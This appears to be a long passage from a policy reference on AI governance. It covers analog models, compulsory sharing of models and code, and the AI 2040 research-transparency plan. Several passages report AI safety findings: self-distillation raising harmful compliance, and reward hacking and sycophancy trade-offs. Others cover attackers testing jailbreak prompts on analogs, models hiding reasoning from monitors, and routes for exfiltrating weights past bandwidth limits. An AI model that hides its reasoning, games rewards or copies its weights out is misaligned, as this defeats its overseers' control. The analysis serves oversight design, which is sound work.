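*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen models trained repeatedly on their own output. In the model with 32 billion weights, compliance with harmful requests rose by 64% on one test and 65% on another. The increase grew with model size, and compliance fell in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion weights.

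Remedies can also have side effects. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that training models with 7 to 70 billion weights to give consistent answers generally reduced reward hacking, or cheating to score well on a task, but made the models more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Each experiment was run five times on models of up to 20 billion weights but only once at 70 billion, so the results at that size are less certain. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering changed how easily users could bypass a model's safety training, with greater changes in larger Qwen models. A vector that seems harmless in an analog could therefore weaken the parent's safeguards.

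Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may emerge only at frontier scale and that research on transfer is young. They still expect most results to carry over, because different networks tend to represent the world in similar ways and capabilities grow smoothly with size. To handle exceptions, they propose continuous testing with developers and regular reviews of the policy. The testing is essential because, as König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, experiments on small models can't by themselves establish that their results hold for large ones. They add that the evidence for smooth growth is strongest for text prediction and mixed for other abilities.

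An analog is therefore better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If researchers find no hidden loyalty in an analog, the parent model could still have one.

### What $92,759 would buy

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of a frontier training budget. Training accounts for $70,053 of that, for 5,700 chip-hours at Amazon's list price of $12.29 an hour. Distillation takes another 1,000 chip-hours and safety training another 700. Three years of hosting costs $1,813.

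5,700 hours provide about 8.2 × 10^21 useful operations at the rate used earlier in this reference, 4 × 10^14 a second. At six operations per weight for each token, that is enough to train a model with 8 billion weights on about 171 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, so the analog would be trained on only about 0.5% as much data, although the mandate requires the data to be identical.

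Real training runs confirm that the estimate is low. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* page reports that Meta used 1.46 million chip-hours to train that model on about 15 trillion tokens. Those chip-hours are 256 times the proposed budget. The position paper bases its estimate on JetMoE, which cost less than $100,000 to train. But Shen and colleagues trained JetMoE for 30,000 chip-hours on only 1.25 trillion tokens, and the model uses 2 billion of its 8 billion weights for each token.

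The cost of using identical data depends mainly on that last feature. DeepSeek's model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion at a time. An analog at the minimum size would have 8 billion weights and, with the same proportions, would use about 245 million at a time. A dense analog would use all 8 billion.

| Training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $12.29 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
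| The proposed budget, 171 billion tokens | 5,700 | $11,400 | $70,053 |
| 8 billion weights, 245 million in use, 33 trillion tokens | 34,000 | $67,000 | $414,000 |
| 8 billion weights, all in use, 33 trillion tokens | 1.1 million | $2.2 million | $13.5 million |
| 80 billion weights, all in use, 33 trillion tokens | 11 million | $22 million | $135 million |

Meta's and JetMoE's runs took roughly three times as long as the assumed rate implies, so the actual costs could be three times higher. A large developer could still easily afford an analog that copied its parent's proportions. A dense analog at the 5% limit would take more computing than pretraining the parent, which would need about 6.7 million chip-hours at the same rate. These figures exclude the parent's reinforcement learning, which the developer would have to repeat under a strict reading of "same objectives".

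A legislature could let developers train the analog on a random sample of the parent's data. The sample would preserve the overall mixture and save most of the cost. But a document that appears once in the full data would have a 0.5% chance of entering a 0.5% sample, so the analog could miss rare material that a dangerous skill depends on.

### Training scripts and trade secrets

The proposal is meant to spare developers from disclosing their infrastructure, fine-grained training data or proprietary optimisers. But a script that reproduces the training has to include the optimiser, which is the method that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. DeepSeek credits its optimiser with faster, more stable training, and says its new design for processing long texts needs only 27% as many operations per token as the previous model's at a length of a million tokens. DeepSeek chose to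 publish these methods, but a closed developer with similar secrets would have to give them to its rivals within three months.

Withholding the scripts would solve only part of the problem, because running the analog's weights requires code for its architecture, which must closely match the parent's. The proposal allows "equivalent documentation" in place of scripts, but documents that omit the optimiser would not let anyone reproduce the training. It would be better to give the scripts to a custodian in confidence and publish only the weights, the code to run them and a general description.

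In response to concerns about intellectual property, Upadhyay and colleagues argue that developers can edit the documentation and that the size range hides the parent's scale. An analog with 8 billion weights would reveal only that its parent has between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion. They also compare the mandate to the rules for generic drugs, under which companies disclose formulas and trial results so that others can make the drug once the patent expires. But a patent protects the drug company until it expires, while publishing a trade secret ends its protection immediately.

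They argue that analogs would be too weak to take customers from frontier models, and note that Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue from its paid model service after it released Llama. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that depends on selling access to models.

The proposal includes four security measures: a delay of up to three months, a security evaluation before release, limits on size, and guidelines on output filtering. The size limit is the most convincing, since a much smaller model should be much less dangerous. Filtering would achieve little because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filter. Attackers could also develop attack prompts on the analog and then try the successful ones on its parent model. The security evaluation is supposed to prevent this, but the close resemblance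 that makes an analog useful to safety researchers also makes it useful to attackers.

### How to publish a useless analog

The mandate caps an analog's size but sets no minimum quality, so a developer could distil for a few hours on easy prompts and publish a poor model of the right size, on time and under the right licence. Auditors could compare the analog's test scores with those of other models of that size. They could also give the analog and its parent the same secret prompts and measure how closely their next-token probabilities agree.

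A developer worried about what its data would reveal could train the analog on a cleaner dataset. Auditors might test whether the analog predicts passages from the parent's training data unusually well. That test would miss a lot, because models usually forget text they saw only once early in training, as König and colleagues note. Comparing the two models' training logs, with correspondence checks like those described for TikTok and Huawei, would be more reliable. But *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that minor changes in training settings can dramatically alter which datasets look best in small models, so a developer could still choose settings that hid a problem and defend them as ordinary tuning.

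The easiest way for a developer to cheat would be to give the analog special safety training, because the proposed budget already includes a separate safety stage for it. Suppose the parent refuses 80% of harmful requests and the analog refuses 90%. Auditors could show with 400 prompts that the gap was not due to chance, but they couldn't show that the developer had cheated, since honest distillation can shift refusal rates by more than 10 percentage points. The statute should therefore require the same safety training for both models and give auditors a copy of the analog saved before its safety training.

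Auditors could also retrain a small analog in full. Among the versions in the table that use identical data, the one requiring the least compute needs about 1,400 chip-days, compared with 2.9 million for the frontier run in the earlier example. Auditors could run the scripts on the original data at the developer's premises and compare the result with the published analog, which would expose false scripts. They would still need the parent's training records to find out whether the parent came from the same recipe.

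Upadhyay and colleagues propose that developers file standard compliance reports, which national AI safety institutes could audit. They leave measuring an analog's fidelity to future work. Until a regulator has such a measure, it could punish a developer for publishing an analog late but would struggle to punish one whose analog doesn't resemble its parent.

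## Compulsory sharing between AI developers

Two other proposals would give a frontier developer's competitors more than a small, deliberately weak model, which would be of little use to them because they already have better ones. Internal model transparency, from the 2026 essay described at the start, would let them use a developer's newest model before the public can. Regulated source, proposed on the online forum LessWrong, would let approved developers read one another's code.

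### Using a rival's best model

Each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spends months inside the company that developed it before release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. During that time, only the developer can use the model, including to build its successor. Internal model transparency would remove this advantage by giving rivals' researchers access to the model as soon as the developer's staff began using it. The model would stay on the developer's servers, so the scheme would need no custodian.

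The argument for the rule starts by supposing that Google DeepMind concentrates on science and Anthropic on coding. DeepMind's Gemini gets an A for scientific research but only a B− for coding. Anthropic can train a version of Claude that gets an A− for coding, then use it to help build another that gets an A+ for science. A strong coding model therefore helps its owner in every field, even one where a rival started ahead, and no company can safely neglect automated AI research.

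Under the rule, DeepMind's researchers could use the coding model that Anthropic had paid to develop. If they also had better scientific data, which the rule would not make them share, they could build a better science model than Anthropic could. Each company would then have a reason to let the others pay for coding models and to spend its own money on something it would not have to share. If they all did this, automated AI research would slow down without a regulator having to decide which models were dangerous.

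As a hypothetical example of when compulsory sharing would work, suppose a better coding model costs $1 billion to develop. It would save each of three developers $600 million in research costs, and a developer that kept it private would gain another $800 million by beating the other two. Without sharing, the model is worth $1.4 billion to its developer, so the developer builds it. With free sharing, it is worth only the $600 million saved, so no developer builds it. But if customers would also pay $500 million to use the model, it is worth $1.1 billion even with sharing, and the developer still builds it.

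The essay acknowledges this limit, since coding models already earn developers a great deal of money. It also notes that a slowdown is harder to agree on when more companies are competing, and predicts that sharing would speed up progress at first. This early acceleration is a serious problem because rivals would benefit from existing models immediately, while lower investment would affect only models that developers had not yet paid for. If AI research is close to being automated, the early acceleration might matter more than the later slowdown.

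The essay gives two other reasons for sharing. It would make it harder for one company to control the most powerful model, and it would let safety teams at other companies test models that now get no outside scrutiny. The OpenAI model that led the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research only, and testers at Anthropic or DeepMind might have noticed a problem first. But independent evaluators could do the same testing without helping a competitor. AI Frontiers argues for more oversight of internal models while protecting them from rival companies.

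Willison (2026) quotes a stricter version from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in which the company with the top-ranked model could not use it for frontier AI research but everyone else could. Howard reasons that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That doesn't follow, because the second-ranked company could use the best model to overtake its owner, which could then do the same in return. (Howard does not want to slow AI research and offered the idea as a challenge to those who do.)

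### Weakened copies, high prices and disputed coverage

The essay on internal model transparency lists three unsolved problems: developers might serve rivals a weakened model, charge them absurd prices, or dispute which companies the rule covers.

An inspector could look for a weakened model by sending the same hidden tasks through an employee's account and a rival's account. If the employee's version completed 60% of the tasks and the rival's 50%, running about 400 on each account would give the inspector an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a gap of five percentage points would take about 1,500 on each. The tasks would have to look like ordinary work, or the developer could recognise them and send them to the full model. The inspector would also have to compare speed, usage limits and the time each version spends reasoning, because a developer could weaken the service without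 changing the weights.

Some differences between the shared version and the internal one would have honest explanations. A model trained on a company's own code might reveal its algorithmic secrets to any rival who asked the right questions, so the developer would want to remove that knowledge before sharing the model. The simplest remedy is to make employees use the shared version too. Any weakness in it would then slow the developer's own research, and the inspector would only have to check whether staff were secretly using a better version.

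The rule could also fail even if nobody cheated. In the example, DeepMind's scientists would send their data and research questions to Anthropic's servers, where Anthropic could read them, so they might prefer to use a worse model of their own. But if Anthropic could not monitor their questions, it would struggle to stop DeepMind from using Claude's answers for distillation. A custodian could host the model and do the monitoring, but this would create another copy that someone could steal.

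A regulator could cap the price at the cost of the computing. A generous cap would defeat the purpose. In the earlier example, two rivals paying $250 million each would bring the model's value back to $1.1 billion, and its developer would build it. A low price would not help rivals if the developer claimed to have no spare chips, so the rule would also have to reserve some of the developer's computing capacity for them.

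Defining which models the duty covers is harder. A developer could avoid the duty by calling a model experimental while fifty engineers used it every day, or by letting only its AI agents use it. A rule could instead start the duty once a model had used a set number of chip-hours on the company's own work, whether people or AI agents gave the instructions. An inspector could check this with the company-wide computing records proposed for limits on AI research.

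An American law would not bind Chinese developers. The essay predicts that China would accept a joint version because those who are behind gain most from sharing, and argues that each side would only have to check that the other's internal models were available to its own researchers. This check is simpler than inspecting datacentres, but it works only for models that the inspectors know about. The essay admits that the American government lacks the technical capacity to verify compliance with rules on internal models even at home.

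### Sharing code among approved developers

*Against the Open Source / Closed Source Dichotomy* proposes regulated source, a middle course between publishing powerful AI, which could let reckless people cause a catastrophe, and leaving it to a few companies that might gain too much control. A publicly accountable body would set standards for uses of AI and for the organisations behind them. It could then require those organisations to share code and other technical knowledge with every organisation that met the standards. Companies would gain less by breaking away from the group, so they would have less reason to race.

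The nearest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully, but as far as the post's author knows, it cannot make a private company share its technology. Regulated source lacks details a statute would need, such as a rule for when it applies, a deadline for sharing and a penalty.

In the comments, one reader objected that the scheme would concentrate power more than closed development does, because anyone can now write AI code and decide who sees it, whereas regulated source code would require permission. The author answered that code would spread to every competent organisation unless the standards were so high that only a few companies could meet them. The reader called this nationalisation in practice and preferred to trust DeepMind's technical skill. The author replied that professional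 bodies, civil society and international organisations could share control of the regulator, and that people could challenge it in court.

Both are partly right because they refer to different kinds of power. The scheme would spread knowledge among approved developers but give the regulator power over who gets approved. If meeting the standards cost $200 million a year, the members would be roughly today's largest companies, and they would have access to one another's methods. A lower cost would let more competitors join but also create more places from which the code could leak.

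Another reader expected the shared code to leak anyway, as Meta's LLaMA had. The author pointed out that organisations usually keep important cryptographic keys secret. But a key is a short string that hardly anyone needs to see, while thousands of engineers would have to read the shared code. If each of 20 members had a 2% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one would be about 33%. A member that lost the regulator's approval would also keep what it had already learned. Under internal model transparency, by contrast, a developer could close a rival's account.

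### Does knowing a rival's progress calm a race?

Under both proposals, developers would learn how far their rivals had got. Economists and philosophers have modelled AI races mathematically and reached different conclusions about whether this helps. None of their models includes rivals using one another's technology.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

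Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Ignorance is always safest, since a team that doesn't know where it stands in the race can't tell when cutting corners on safety would let it win. Public knowledge is usually less safe than private knowledge, but it can be safer when enmity is low and taking risks matters more than skill, as in the second row.

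With full information, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Compulsory sharing would narrow the lead, which could lower the safety level. With *e* = 0.8, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.5. If sharing cut the lead to 0.1, the safety level would fall to 0.125 and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to about 88%. Sharing could also bring more teams into contention. With *e* and μ both at 1 and full information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries could reduce enmity, but companies that share only to avoid a fine may not trust each other any more than before.

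The model has a single winner and no chance to respond to a rival's move. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms decide when to stop. Both advance at the same speed, and stopping is permanent. As long as either firm keeps going, there is a risk of a disaster that ends all profits. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, neither goes beyond the point where the extra profit no longer justifies the risk. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium, meaning neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone.

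Faster news of a stop can make matters worse when each firm suspects that the other will never stop. In the paper's numerical example, with its unit of time read as a year, firms discount future profits by 10% a year and racing brings a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. Suppose each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes three years on average, rational firms might both stop at once, though racing forever is also an equilibrium. If it takes one year, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because a firm now loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and both are tempted to wait. If it takes three months, stopping first is worthwhile for a firm that thinks its rival is likely enough to keep racing, and the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 56%.

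Internal model transparency fits this model poorly because it can't show that a rival has stopped. A new model proves that the rival has continued, but if none appears, the rival could be hiding its latest work.

The rule better fits a later model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which firms can speed up, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm racing at full speed, and there is danger only when the leading model is ahead of safety research. Two firms can hold themselves to the pace of safety research because each expects the other to race if it cheats. But if models stay hidden for a time after development, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is very low, firms race however quickly they see each other's models. When it is high enough, they can show restraint despite any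 delay. At levels in between, they can do so only if the delay is below a certain limit.

For example, suppose a year of racing multiplies a firm's profit by 2.7, while a year of racing by its rival cuts that profit by 55%. Firms discount the future at 25% a year, safety research advances at half the speed of racing, and disaster arrives at a rate of 15% a year whenever models are ahead of safety research. In units of current yearly profit, keeping pace is worth 6.67. Racing in secret for *L* years before detection is worth 10*e*^(0.2*L*) − 5, where *e* here is the mathematical constant 2.718. The two are equal when *L* is about 0.77, or nine months, so cheating would be more profitable if models stayed hidden for longer than that.

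This is the best theoretical support for making developers reveal internal models, but it doesn't show that rivals need to use them. A shorter delay allows restraint but doesn't guarantee it, because racing together remains an equilibrium at every delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company, such as the research organisation METR, could report on the company's progress. That would shorten the delay without helping competitors catch up, which avoids the danger in the 2013 model. Clark similarly calls for ways to verify what companies report, and compares them with nuclear arms control.

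### Antitrust questions

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to fix prices or hold back products. A statute that required developers to share models could protect them from antitrust liability for doing so, but they would learn about each other's unreleased products and computing costs. They could use that knowledge to keep prices high or delay a release that customers wanted. A regulator could reduce this risk by setting the access price itself and barring researchers who used rival models from discussing them with their own sales staff.

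The slowdown is a more awkward problem because it is the purpose of the rule. Developers that each slow down independently because they expect their rivals to respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, are less likely to break the law than developers that sign an agreement to slow down. Developers that wanted firm commitments would probably ask Congress for an exemption. Smaller companies might object, particularly if they had no right to use the shared models and had to wait months for the public versions.

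Developers might also respond to free-riding by paying for research together. In the earlier example, three companies could split the $1 billion cost of the coding model, each spending about $333 million to save $600 million. Competition authorities often tolerate joint research because it avoids duplicated work, but here it would restore the investment in automated AI research that the rule is supposed to discourage. A legislature that wanted the slowdown would therefore have to restrict joint projects too.

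## Publishing all frontier AI research: the AI 2040 plan

The AI Futures Project would publish a developer's discoveries to the world, whereas internal model transparency and regulated source would keep them within the industry. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, so that superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all mental work) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. One part of the plan, called total research transparency, would make nearly all frontier research public at once. Axios' *First look* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors and a former OpenAI researcher, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights".

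Under the plan, American and Chinese monitors would jointly act as custodian. Material would become public as soon as anyone asked for it, so the plan has no release trigger in the usual sense.

### Two kinds of datacentre, three databases

The plan separates the chips that run finished models from the chips that develop new ones. Inference datacentres would accept any request from outside but release only the answers of approved models. R&D datacentres would hold all training runs and experiments, and technology companies would still own and operate these sites, with several companies on each campus. American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to help make sure that every company logged its work in two internal databases. A third, public database would record everything that entered or left.

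| Database | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Weights, the network's internal activity, some datasets and hyperparameters | Nobody, including the company's own staff |
| Transparent internal | Code, prompts, AI models' written reasoning and everything else | People working inside the security boundary |
| Transparent public | Everything that enters or leaves the datacentre | Everyone |

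A university researcher could ask an AI inside the datacentre to search the internal database and write a report on how a company had trained its latest model. The request and the report would appear in the public database. The researcher could also rent chips in the datacentre and run experiments on a half-trained model, with the same access as the company's staff.

The group would keep the weights secret because removing the safety training from a finished model takes far less computing than building an equivalent model from published code. Customers' conversations would also stay out of the public database, but governments could see most of them. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that the plan sets worldwide limits on how much computing can run without keeping records of what users type. The limit is equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for computing with the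 strictest privacy, and 100 billion for computing without it. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with a much larger private share.

The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan. A more independent report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), also concludes that countries could verify rules for datacentre AI within a few years with a serious effort. One scheme it describes would need special hardware in each datacentre and a separate datacentre, checked by both sides, to analyse sensitive records without revealing them.

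### What the bandwidth limit protects

The plan would limit outgoing data from the R&D datacentres to about one megabyte a second. The time a file would take to leave is its size divided by that rate.

| Material | Size | Time at one megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| A file of code | 10 megabytes | 10 seconds |
| A large collection of code | 1 gigabyte | 17 minutes |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 12 days |
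| 33 trillion tokens of training text, at four bytes each | 132 terabytes | 4.2 years |

The limit therefore protects training data very well, weights fairly well and algorithms hardly at all. This is deliberate because the group expects almost all algorithms to become public immediately.

A thief using the whole connection could copy a terabyte of weights in only twelve days, or three if each weight were first rounded from two bytes to half a byte. But the public database would show the traffic, so the theft would be easy to notice. Hiding the weights inside ordinary files would be safer for the thief but much slower. If hidden data made up 1% of the traffic, a terabyte would take just over three years to leave and ten terabytes would take 32 years. Astral Codex Ten writes that stealing the weights over the network would take "decades", which is right for a large model and a cautious thief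 but wrong for a thief who could use the full connection.

The rule would also have to cover copies of the same weights stored in several places. If ten campuses held copies and each had its own limit, thieves could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in little more than a day. The limit can't apply to the link that carries finished models to the inference datacentres, because files that large need a fast link. A thief would probably attack that link first.

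Developers could exploit the limit as well. The plan would auction the outgoing bandwidth, so a company could buy most of it for harmless files and delay the release of embarrassing ones. It could also hide a discovery in the opaque database by labelling it a dataset or a hyperparameter. No person may open that database, so the auditors would have to rely on AI to find the discovery. If a team worked out an idea in conversation and wrote down only the resulting code, the public would have to guess why it worked.

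### How much would leak

The group also considered three stricter options. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded boundary, and the public would get only reports that both governments had approved and perhaps redacted. The researchers could still go home, and most leaks would come from them. Algorithmic security, described earlier, would also keep the researchers inside. The third option is to halt all AI research that needs large amounts of computing. In the scenario, such a halt lasts about six months in 2029.

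The group estimated what fraction of algorithmic progress would leak under the first three. The right-hand column below shows how much a secret AI project would gain if the best methods became ten times as efficient. The fractions apply on a logarithmic scale, so if half of a hundredfold improvement leaked, the project would get a tenfold improvement.

| Option | Share that leaks | Secret project's gain from a tenfold improvement |
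|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.7 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3.0 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.4 times |
| Halt | No estimate, since there would be little to leak | None |

All three percentages are guesses, like the 14% quoted earlier, and the group doesn't say over what period the leaks would occur. The figure for full publication is only 67% because some progress consists of huge datasets that would stay in-house.

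The group's preference for publication depends partly on the middle figure. If filtered transparency would leak 47%, publishing everything adds only 20 percentage points. But if good security could hold the leak to 20%, a secret project would gain a factor of 1.6 under filtered transparency instead of 3.0, and the downside of publishing everything would look much larger. The group also prefers publication because it worries more about governments regulating badly than about secret projects. It says the wider agreement could also work with filtered transparency.

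### What METR could not ask

The best evidence for publication comes from a METR employee who tried to inform the public without it. METR, which assesses the risks of AI models, spent several months preparing a *Frontier Risk Report* on whether companies might lose control of their AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. The employee, who ran the process, describes it on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

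METR had to write its questions in advance, and each one needed an obvious connection to the risk of AI acting against its developers' intentions. It could ask whether any models reasoned in "neuralese" (numbers that people can't read) instead of words, and all four companies said no. But METR could not ask the companies to describe their training process in detail, which might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

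The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the information. In METR's first test from inside a company, only one employee knew the details, and he spent three weeks hiding them from his manager. Once METR could talk to more people, those people raised many points that the small group had missed.

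Some of these problems require compulsory access more than publication. METR depended on the companies' goodwill, whereas an evaluator with legal powers like the European Commission's could ask open questions and refuse redactions. It would still have to keep the answers within a small group, which only wider disclosure would fix. The METR employee expects a more limited system based on outside audits and is helping to build one, but thinks anything less than full transparency would make powerful AI harder to trust.

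Publication would also make vague rules easier to enforce. For example, many companies say they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, because a model might learn to hide its real reasons. An auditor would struggle to define "too much" in advance. If the training records were public, researchers at rival companies could object as soon as they saw something reckless. A company trying to cheat would have to predict every analysis that thousands of outsiders might run, which is harder than deceiving a few overworked officials.

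The AI Futures Project uses neuralese as an example of how publication would change companies' incentives. Many researchers think it would be safer to avoid neuralese, but each company has a reason to study it in case a rival does so first. Under total research transparency, everyone would see a company's attempt and could copy the results, so the company would have less to gain by starting. If only government auditors could see the research, a company that got neuralese to work would still have an advantage to protect, and a reason to persuade the auditors that it was safe.

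### Secret projects and sudden breakthroughs

Published algorithms would help a government or company that was secretly breaking the agreement. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an author's reply to this concern, which is that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. The plan would therefore let computing power grow under supervision while regulators restricted the search for better algorithms.

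One branch of the scenario gives a Chinese secret project the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. If published methods made the secret project's chips 4.7 times as productive, they would do the work of about 2.4 million chips using the old methods. The supervised projects would have about 100 million chips and the same new methods. Under these assumptions, ordinary algorithmic progress would not let the secret project catch up.

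If a breakthrough made powerful AI possible on a few thousand chips, the number of chips would no longer matter much. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan answers that such leaps have been rare, but would worry more if there were a reason to expect much more effort to go into finding them. The plan itself may provide that reason, because it would use billions of AI systems as capable as top human experts to work on safety, and one of its authors concedes that solving the safety problem probably requires some algorithmic progress. Regulators could ban the most dangerous lines of research, but they might not recognise one until the results were public.

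Another reader pointed out that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous. The plan would ban new advanced open-weight models, but people already have copies of the old ones.

### Safety research for show

The group admits that publication might encourage "safety theater". If test results are public, a company can't hide a finding that its model lies to users, so it may decide not to run the test. Under filtered transparency, a bad result would be less embarrassing because only auditors and perhaps other companies would see it.

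Letting outsiders rent chips in the R&D datacentres would partly solve this problem. A university could run the test that the company had avoided. But it would have to think of the test first, and the company's staff usually know best where their model is likely to fail. A rule could require a standard set of tests for every model and let companies add others.

### Would companies still invest?

Publication would encourage the same free-riding as compulsory sharing. A reader of the launch post predicted either a sharp fall in investment or a shift towards research useful only with a company's own data or hardware. The AI Futures Project welcomes the fall in investment because it wants progress to come mainly from more computing power. It also welcomes the shift, because discoveries tied to particular hardware or huge datasets are harder for secret projects to copy. But these discoveries would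 also let a leading company keep its lead, so publication would not remove the reason to race as completely as the group suggests.

Other readers doubted that publication would slow research at all. The first company to use a discovery can still profit before its competitors catch up. Researchers also like to publish, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI once attracted talented people by letting them. Google's publication of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helped OpenAI and Anthropic build their businesses. According to one participant in the discussion, one of the plan's authors agreed on a podcast that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" would have to come from regulation.

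That concession weakens one of the main arguments for publishing everything. If regulators have to restrict dangerous research anyway, publication mainly helps them find it, and they could find some of it through confidential monitoring, with fewer leaks.

### Why leading companies and governments would object

Total research transparency would take away much of a leading developer's value. In the United States, it would also invite the constitutional challenges described earlier. The METR employee, who supports the idea, says it would mean forcing the world's most powerful companies to wipe out enormously valuable intellectual property and asking the American government to give up much of its lead over China.

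In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the two governments would be bargaining over this very lead. China would want the algorithms and the time to catch up, which Washington would be least willing to grant. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The critical essay on the plan adds that China might not feel the need for a deal, because it trails by perhaps eight months in AI and leads in robots, batteries and electricity. An author answered that whichever country is falling behind will want an agreement more. That is probably true, but it also means the country in front will want one less.

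The authors put the chance of their plan or something like it happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

### If one country withdrew

International agreements on dangerous technology often end early. Astral Codex Ten cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and New START, the American-Russian nuclear weapons treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. To prepare for this, the AI 2040 plan would let each side destroy the other's chips. Kokotajlo wants the datacentres built after the agreement to be destroyed if it collapses, so that neither country could use them to race faster than before.

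Nothing similar could be done about the algorithms. Suppose the agreement lasts five years, the best published methods become ten times as efficient, and both countries then destroy all the datacentres they built in that time. They would restart the race with their old chips, but each chip would do ten times as much useful work. Other countries, and anyone else who had downloaded the research, would have the same methods. The group accepts that nobody can erase an algorithm from people's memories, which is another reason it wants to limit how many algorithms researchers discover.

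Full publication also makes it harder to punish the country that left. It could stop publishing its own work and keep reading everyone else's. The remaining countries could cut it off only by ending publication for everybody. Under filtered transparency, they could instead expel its auditors and stop sending it reports.

Even that penalty would be weaker if the plan slowed algorithmic progress, because the research a departing country had already collected would stay useful for longer. At the recent sixfold annual rate, a country that lost access and discovered nothing new would need six times as much computing as its rivals to get the same results a year later. If regulators had slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, it would need only 1.5 times as much.

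Destroying chips is a far more severe response, and it is unclear when a government would use it. Experts could argue for months about whether a new training method broke the agreement, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critical essay objects that the plan offers no procedure for settling such disputes before one side resorts to destroying chips. An author replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and thought even this arrangement was safer than an unsupervised race.

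The chips might not be destroyed in time. *Plan A*, the group's list of suggestions for further work, reports Tom Davidson's criticism that the agreement would build up "dry tinder", large numbers of chips that a country could quickly turn to forbidden research if supervision broke down. The group says limiting chips instead of algorithms would address this and be easier to enforce. It would also make publication less risky, because a country that left the agreement with the algorithms would have fewer chips to run them on.

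Governments could reduce the risk further by starting with filtered transparency and publishing more once the monitoring had worked for a few years. They can't make records confidential again after publishing them. In the meantime, outside researchers would face some of the limits that METR did. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules. During that first stage, publication would give China American research with nothing in return, so a confidential deposit would make more sense.

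## Cryptographic custody and timed release

The custodian of a confidential deposit could leak it, open it early or refuse to open it when the law requires. Cryptography can take away some of these choices. In 1993 the United States government tried to use a simple version of this idea to persuade people to trust it with the encryption keys for their telephone calls.

### The Clipper chip

The National Security Agency designed the Clipper chip to scramble telephone conversations while letting police with legal authority listen. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), each device would have two secret keys, which the government would keep in separate databases. To unscramble a call, police would have to show both key holders a wiretap authorisation, normally a court order. Neither holder could unscramble anything alone. The key holders were in effect custodians,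 with the authorisation as the release trigger.

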